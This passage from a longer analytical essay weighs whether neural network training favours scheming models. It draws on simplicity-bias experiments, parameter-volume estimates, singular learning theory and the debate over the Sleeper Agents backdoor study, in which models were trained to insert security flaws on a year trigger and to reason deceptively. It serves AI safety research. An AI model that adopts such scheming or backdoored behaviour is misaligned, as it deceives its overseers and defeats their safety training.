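*P*(*f*) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's description length. The constants *a* and *b* are the same for every function. No algorithm can calculate the true description length, so Mingard and colleagues write out the function's outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and measure how much a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) shortens it. This method exploits repetition and can miss other patterns.

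The bound ensures that complicated functions are rare, but a simple function can be rare too. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, a function of 20 bits has a probability of at most about one in a million, and a function of 25 bits at most about one in 33 million. But if the network's design makes the simpler function awkward to compute, its probability could be one in a trillion, and the more complicated function could be thousands of times as likely. So even if we knew the exact description lengths of a schemer and an honest model, we couldn't tell from the bound which was more probable.

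Mingard and colleagues tested how much the bias towards simple functions matters by varying its strength. They used networks that take seven bits as input and give one bit as output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. With a particular type of neuron, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks with narrow and wide starting ranges on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64.

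On simple targets, the networks with the wide range generalised much worse, even though they were still strongly biased towards simple functions. The simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the number of functions with description length *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. In the networks with the narrow range, the probability of each function fell with *K* at about the same rate as the number of functions rose, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. In the networks with the wide range, the probability fell more slowly than the number of functions rose, so most random networks computed complicated functions. Widening the range also hurt generalisation on handwritten digits and small photographs.

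This contest between numbers and weights is the same one as in Hubinger's sum over deceptive objectives, and the sum depends on the two cancelling exactly. Suppose that each extra bit of description multiplies the probability by 2^(−*α*) instead of by ½. With *a* as the length of the aligned objective, *c* as the length of "long-term goal" and *b* as the number of free bits, the odds of a schemer become

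2^((1 − *α*)*b* + *α*(*a* − *c*)) to 1.

The number of free bits drops out only if *α* is exactly 1. With *a* at 20 and *c* at 15, as in the earlier illustration, and with every objective stored in a fixed format, the odds are:

| *α* | 10 free bits | 100 free bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 to 1 | about 23,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 23 to 1 | 1 to 23 |

A 10% change in the strength of the bias can therefore make the number of possible goals decisive in either direction. Results from networks with seven inputs suggest that *α* is close to 1 for ordinary designs, but they measure complete functions with 128 outputs. This work gives no comparable figure for goals stored inside a larger network, and an estimate could easily be off by 10%.

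The strength of the bias also varies between neural networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks with specialised neurons that favour complexity instead. It then describes research from the same year in which transformers preferred simple functions so strongly that the researchers could construct noisy data sets the transformers failed to learn from.

### The volume behind a trained network

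The experiments above estimate probabilities for functions on small sets of inputs. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to directly measure the parameter space around trained networks. Belrose is also a co-author of the 2024 critique.

The method starts from a trained network and moves its parameters in a random direction until the outputs change by more than a set amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the size of the surrounding region, which is then weighted by the initialisation distribution to estimate the probability that a random initialisation would land there. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that this would happen about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts.

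They also repeated Huang and colleagues' poisoning experiment on an image network with 3.4 million parameters. They trained the poisoned network to do badly on a second set of images, and it ended up with a smaller region than the ordinary network. For about the first 30,000 training steps, its region was often larger, and it shrank below the ordinary network's only as the poisoned network began to overfit. The difference also appeared when they measured both regions using clean training images, on which the two networks behave alike.

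The last of these results comes closest to the problem of scheming. It shows that two networks can behave the same way on the training data but still differ in volume, and that researchers can detect the difference without knowing where the bad behaviour would appear. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates may eventually help find backdoors or scheming.

The volume estimates are far too imprecise to measure a schemer's simplicity advantage. A simple version of the method gives answers that are, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small, because most directions lead quickly to the edge of the region while a few very long ones contain most of the volume. Sampling more heavily in the flat directions helps, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close the improved figures are to the truth. Carlsmith's upper estimate was that a schemer could use 50 fewer parameters, or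 50 bits, to refer to its goal. That corresponds to 15 orders of magnitude, which would be undetectable in an estimate that could be off by millions. Poisoning is detectable because it forces a network to store wrong answers for many images, whereas a schemer's different goal might take very little information to store.

Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish two claims about training. The stronger claim is that training draws networks exactly in proportion to their prior probability and their fit to the data. They think this is probably false for real networks, and show that it fails even for a simple bowl-shaped loss, where gradient descent settles faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. The weaker claim, which they find reasonable, is that the probability of training ending in a separate region is proportional to that region's total volume. Their results are consistent with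 this claim but do not confirm it. A version of the counting argument based on parameters could rely on the weaker claim alone, as long as schemers and honest models occupy different regions.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory uses a related measure, the *local learning coefficient*. Take a trained network at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

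*V*(*ε*) ∼ *ε*^*λ*,

where *λ* is the coefficient. If every weight matters independently, *λ* is half the number of weights. Redundant weights make it smaller, because the network can move along them without increasing the loss.

Three possible loss functions for a network with two weights, each between −1 and 1, show the difference:

| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 | *λ* |
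|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² (both weights must be 0) | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 |
| *a*² (only *a* must be 0) | 10% | 1% | ½ |
| *a*²*b*² (either weight must be 0) | 33% | 5.6% | ½ |

Making the standard a hundred times stricter cuts the first share by a factor of 100, the second by 10 and the third by about 6. The third loss has the same *λ* as the second but also a slowly changing logarithmic factor. When the standard is strict, solutions with a small *λ* take up most of the space that meets it.

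*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this measure to description length. A sender can transmit a data set by first sending a model of it and then the corrections. The model doesn't have to be exact, so the sender can specify a region of parameter space, which takes log₂(total volume / region's volume) bits. A larger region takes fewer bits. More data justify a more precise model, and the paper proves that the extra length grows as *λ* log *n* for *n* data points, apart from smaller terms. If *λ* is 100, each doubling of the data adds about 100 bits.

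The network's design now replaces the programming language in Hubinger's version, so nobody has to choose a universal computer. "Simple" also doesn't just mean "likely to come out of training", because the volume can be estimated separately. Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with a larger estimated coefficient were harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

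These are the largest networks in any of the measurements here, but the coefficient describes how much a whole model has learned from its data and doesn't rank motives. A commenter under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* warned against treating it as Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch. The coefficient measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right. The estimates also depend on how researchers define "almost right". Scherlis and Belrose required the outputs to stay the same rather than the loss to stay low, and their volumes shrank at about the rate expected if there were no redundancy.

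### From volume to program length

A theorem linking parameter volume to program length would let proponents apply Hubinger's argument to neural networks. In early 2025, Lucius Bushnaq sketched one in *Proof idea*. He hoped to show that an ideal learner using recurrent networks is equivalent to one using the universal prior restricted to programs of limited length, memory and running time. His September 2025 Goodfire post, *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, proves a more modest result.

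It considers an ideal learner that starts with equal probability for every setting of the weights within some range and updates on each example in turn. Take any one network in that range that predicts the data well. The learner's total error, in bits, is at most that network's total error, plus a small tolerance, plus

log₂(volume of the whole range / volume of the settings that behave almost the same on every input).

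The last term works like a description length. If a good network takes up one part in 2^1,000 of the space, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits by not knowing it in advance. The standard bound for the universal prior has the same form, with program length in place of the logarithm.

Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume that new examples resemble old ones, which makes it more relevant to scheming than ordinary theories of generalisation. But it limits the total error, and a single catastrophe adds very little to the total. A learner that gives betrayal a 50% chance on one occasion adds one bit. Even a bound of 1,000 bits, which would be impressive for a large model, would allow many such occasions.

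To equate the two kinds of learning, Bushnaq would need to show that each can imitate the other with little overhead. He thinks a computer with enough time and memory can imitate a network, so something like that direction probably holds. The other direction requires that any short program be represented by a correspondingly large volume of a network's parameter settings, which is probably false for arbitrary designs. For example, a family of polynomials also has adjustable parameters, but he doubts that choosing them at random is much like choosing programs at random. He originally expected the claim to hold for designs that can simulate a computer, such as transformers that write out their reasoning. The proof turned out to be harder than he thought, because it is difficult to stop a network's unused weights from interfering with the computation.

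That difficulty affects Hubinger's argument because short programs get their higher prior probability from the irrelevant bits that can follow them. If a network's unused weights do matter, short programs lose some of that advantage, by an amount that depends on the network's design. The theorem also covers an ideal learner, so applying it to SGD would require assuming that SGD behaves like one.

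### Short, smooth or quick to learn

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. This matters here because the argument for scheming works only if one particular notion, short description, applies to goals.

*Parity* functions show how much the inductive bias of trained networks can differ from the universal prior. A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain fixed positions are 1. The program for it is very short. Specifying ten positions out of a hundred takes about 44 bits, and the rest is a line of code. Yet *Sometimes less is more* describes parity as a standard hard case for gradient-based learning. It cites a 2025 proof that, for networks with one hidden layer, gives a lower bound on the difficulty that grows exponentially with the number of selected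 bits. A network trained in the usual way may not find a rule that a learner using the universal prior would find from a modest number of examples.

Critics of the counting argument can explain the parity results by *frequency bias*, also called spectral bias. Belrose prefers to reason from this bias and calls the research on it rigorous and grounded in facts about network designs. A function's frequency is how quickly its output changes as its input changes. Networks often learn the low-frequency part of a target first, such as a broad curve, and the high-frequency part, such as fine ripples on that curve, much later. Parity is as high-frequency as a function can be, since flipping any one of the selected bits reverses the answer. Where short description and low frequency disagree, as they do for parity, the evidence favours frequency bias.

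Frequency bias, the tendency of networks to prefer smooth functions, would count against scheming if betrayal required a sharp change in behaviour between two inputs that the network represents almost identically. A test and a real opportunity to escape might differ by only a few words. But a capable model transforms its input through many layers, and somewhere inside it may represent how likely it is to get caught. Behaviour that varies smoothly with that quantity is low-frequency relative to the model's representation, even if it changes abruptly with the text. We therefore can't infer much about scheming in a large language model from frequency bias unless we also know what the model represents.

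The critics also cite evidence that some deep networks act like collections of shallow ones. In a *residual network*, each layer adds its output to a running total, so information can take a path that skips most of the layers. A network with 100 such layers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths. If training mostly strengthens the short ones, the network will be better at combining many short computations than at following one long chain of reasoning. Transformers add up their layers' outputs in the same way.

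This bears on scheming because a schemer has to reason from its goal to its behaviour, and a bias towards shallow computation penalises those extra steps more than a count of the total computation would suggest. But the usual argument takes only a few steps, such as Carlsmith's ten, and a model that writes out its reasoning can run the whole network again for each word. The bias therefore hinders silent scheming within a single pass much more than it hinders scheming by a model that can think at length before it answers.

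Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, had more success in predicting what a network will learn, by using a notion of simplicity based on the network itself. They estimated the description length of a rule from how many examples the network needed to learn it. They then assumed that training on *N* examples selects the rule with the smallest total of

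description length + *N* × (extra bits per example from imperfect predictions).

The networks had to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. The colour of the digit gave a simple but unreliable clue, and its shape gave a better one that was harder to learn. In other experiments, the images also had watermarks, which gave an even better clue but required the network to memorise many patterns. As the theory predicts, networks relied on simple clues when data were scarce and switched to more complicated ones when there were enough examples to justify the added complexity. Across all the variations, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

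Suppose colour takes 100 bits to describe and loses half a bit per example, while shape takes 600 bits and loses nothing. The network should switch to shape after 1,000 examples. If a schemer and an honest model both earn full reward, the second term, the loss on the data, is zero for both, so no amount of data produces a switch and description length alone determines which one the network learns. The same was true in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, where both features fit the data perfectly and the network learned colour. But both studies concern image features, which appear in every training example, so a network can learn them from the data. Nothing in the training data shows the network what a schemer's goal is, so there is no obvious way to measure how many examples it would take to learn one.

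### The dispute over *Sleeper Agents*

When Belrose and Turner objected to his formalism, Hubinger agreed that theoretical reasoning about inductive bias is "quite fraught" and pointed to an experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). He and his colleagues had trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it was 2024. Some of the models also wrote out deceptive reasoning before answering. The team then tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour.

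It disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones. Hubinger wrote that the results "empirically disprove the hypothesis that deceptive reasoning will be naturally regularized away". According to that hypothesis, training removes deceptive reasoning because it uses resources unnecessarily, so the experiment bears on the disadvantages that might offset a schemer's simpler goal.

Turner replied that the experiment showed only that a model with an explicitly trained backdoor keeps it when later trained on something else. It didn't address deceptive reasoning that a model develops for itself as a means to some other goal. He thought it provided a tiny amount of evidence, and that results on how well instruction-following generalises outweighed it. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the experiment by far the strongest evidence available on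 the question.

He also thought that Turner was overlooking the written reasoning. During safety training, the models reasoned deceptively before giving well-behaved answers. Training could have removed that reasoning but didn't, and when the team trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the reasoning became more deceptive. Turner answered that the weights behind directly trained deception are probably very different from those behind deception that a model concludes from its own goals, and that training might affect them differently. He imagined a reverse experiment in which somebody implants kind behaviour behind a trigger and then trains the model to be mean everywhere else. If the kindness survived, he argued, nobody would conclude that training can't remove aligned reasoning in general.

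Turner is right about what the experiment can show. The counting argument is about which kind of model training finds, while *Sleeper Agents* tests whether training removes a kind that somebody has deliberately put there. Hubinger's point about written reasoning still supports a narrower claim, that in large models the disadvantage of some extra deceptive reasoning was too small for safety training to eliminate that reasoning. This fits the suggestion that the disadvantage disappears when a network has capacity to spare, and it weakens the case for relying on a speed penalty.

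The result also poses a problem for the counting argument itself, because Hubinger counts models on the assumption of low path dependence, under which training ends at the same solution wherever it starts. In this experiment, models with and without the backdoor went through the same safety training and came out different. The safety training may have been too brief to reach the solution that the inductive bias favours, but developers also train their products for a limited time, so a model's history may matter more than the volume or simplicity of its final state.

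### From small networks to large language models

Developers first train a large language model to predict text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning. If a model is going to scheme, it will probably start during the second stage, when it has the knowledge to do so and something to gain. But almost all the measurements in this section come from networks that started with random weights and learned one task from fixed, labelled examples.

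These results carry over to larger networks in one respect. Simple functions take up more of parameter space for a mathematical reason, and nothing suggests that this reason stops applying as networks grow. It would be very surprising if training selected uniformly among all the functions that fit a language model's data. However, in a 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of why one works better than another. They attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases from the training procedure, beyond the simplicity bias that networks have before training. Whether a model schemes is much more like the second question, since a schemer also generalises well.

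Pretraining changes which solutions are easy for a network to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned much of the structure in its data, so it can learn complicated rules from fewer examples. Urdshals and colleagues mention a language model with 335 million parameters for which adjusting just 200 parameters was enough to reach 90% of its full performance on a new task. This supports the pointer argument, because it suggests that later training mostly redirects what a model already knows. Both honest and dishonest goals would then take little additional information to specify.

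Reinforcement learning adds a filter that none of these experiments contains, because a model has to produce a behaviour before a reward can strengthen it. A network that learns from labelled examples is shown the right answer every time, whatever it would have done. Suppose a pretrained model acts out of a wish to help in one attempt in a hundred, and out of a long-term plan of its own in one attempt in a billion. If both earn full reward, training strengthens both in proportion, and the wish to help remains ten million times as common as the plan. If the starting frequencies were reversed, the plan would remain more common by the same factor.

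The starting frequencies of the two motives come from pretraining on human text, which describes many helpful people and a fair number of schemers. Neither the initialisation distribution nor the length of a goal in an idealised programming language is much help in estimating these frequencies. Researchers could try to measure them in a pretrained model, but they would have to distinguish the motives by something other than the behaviour that earns the reward.
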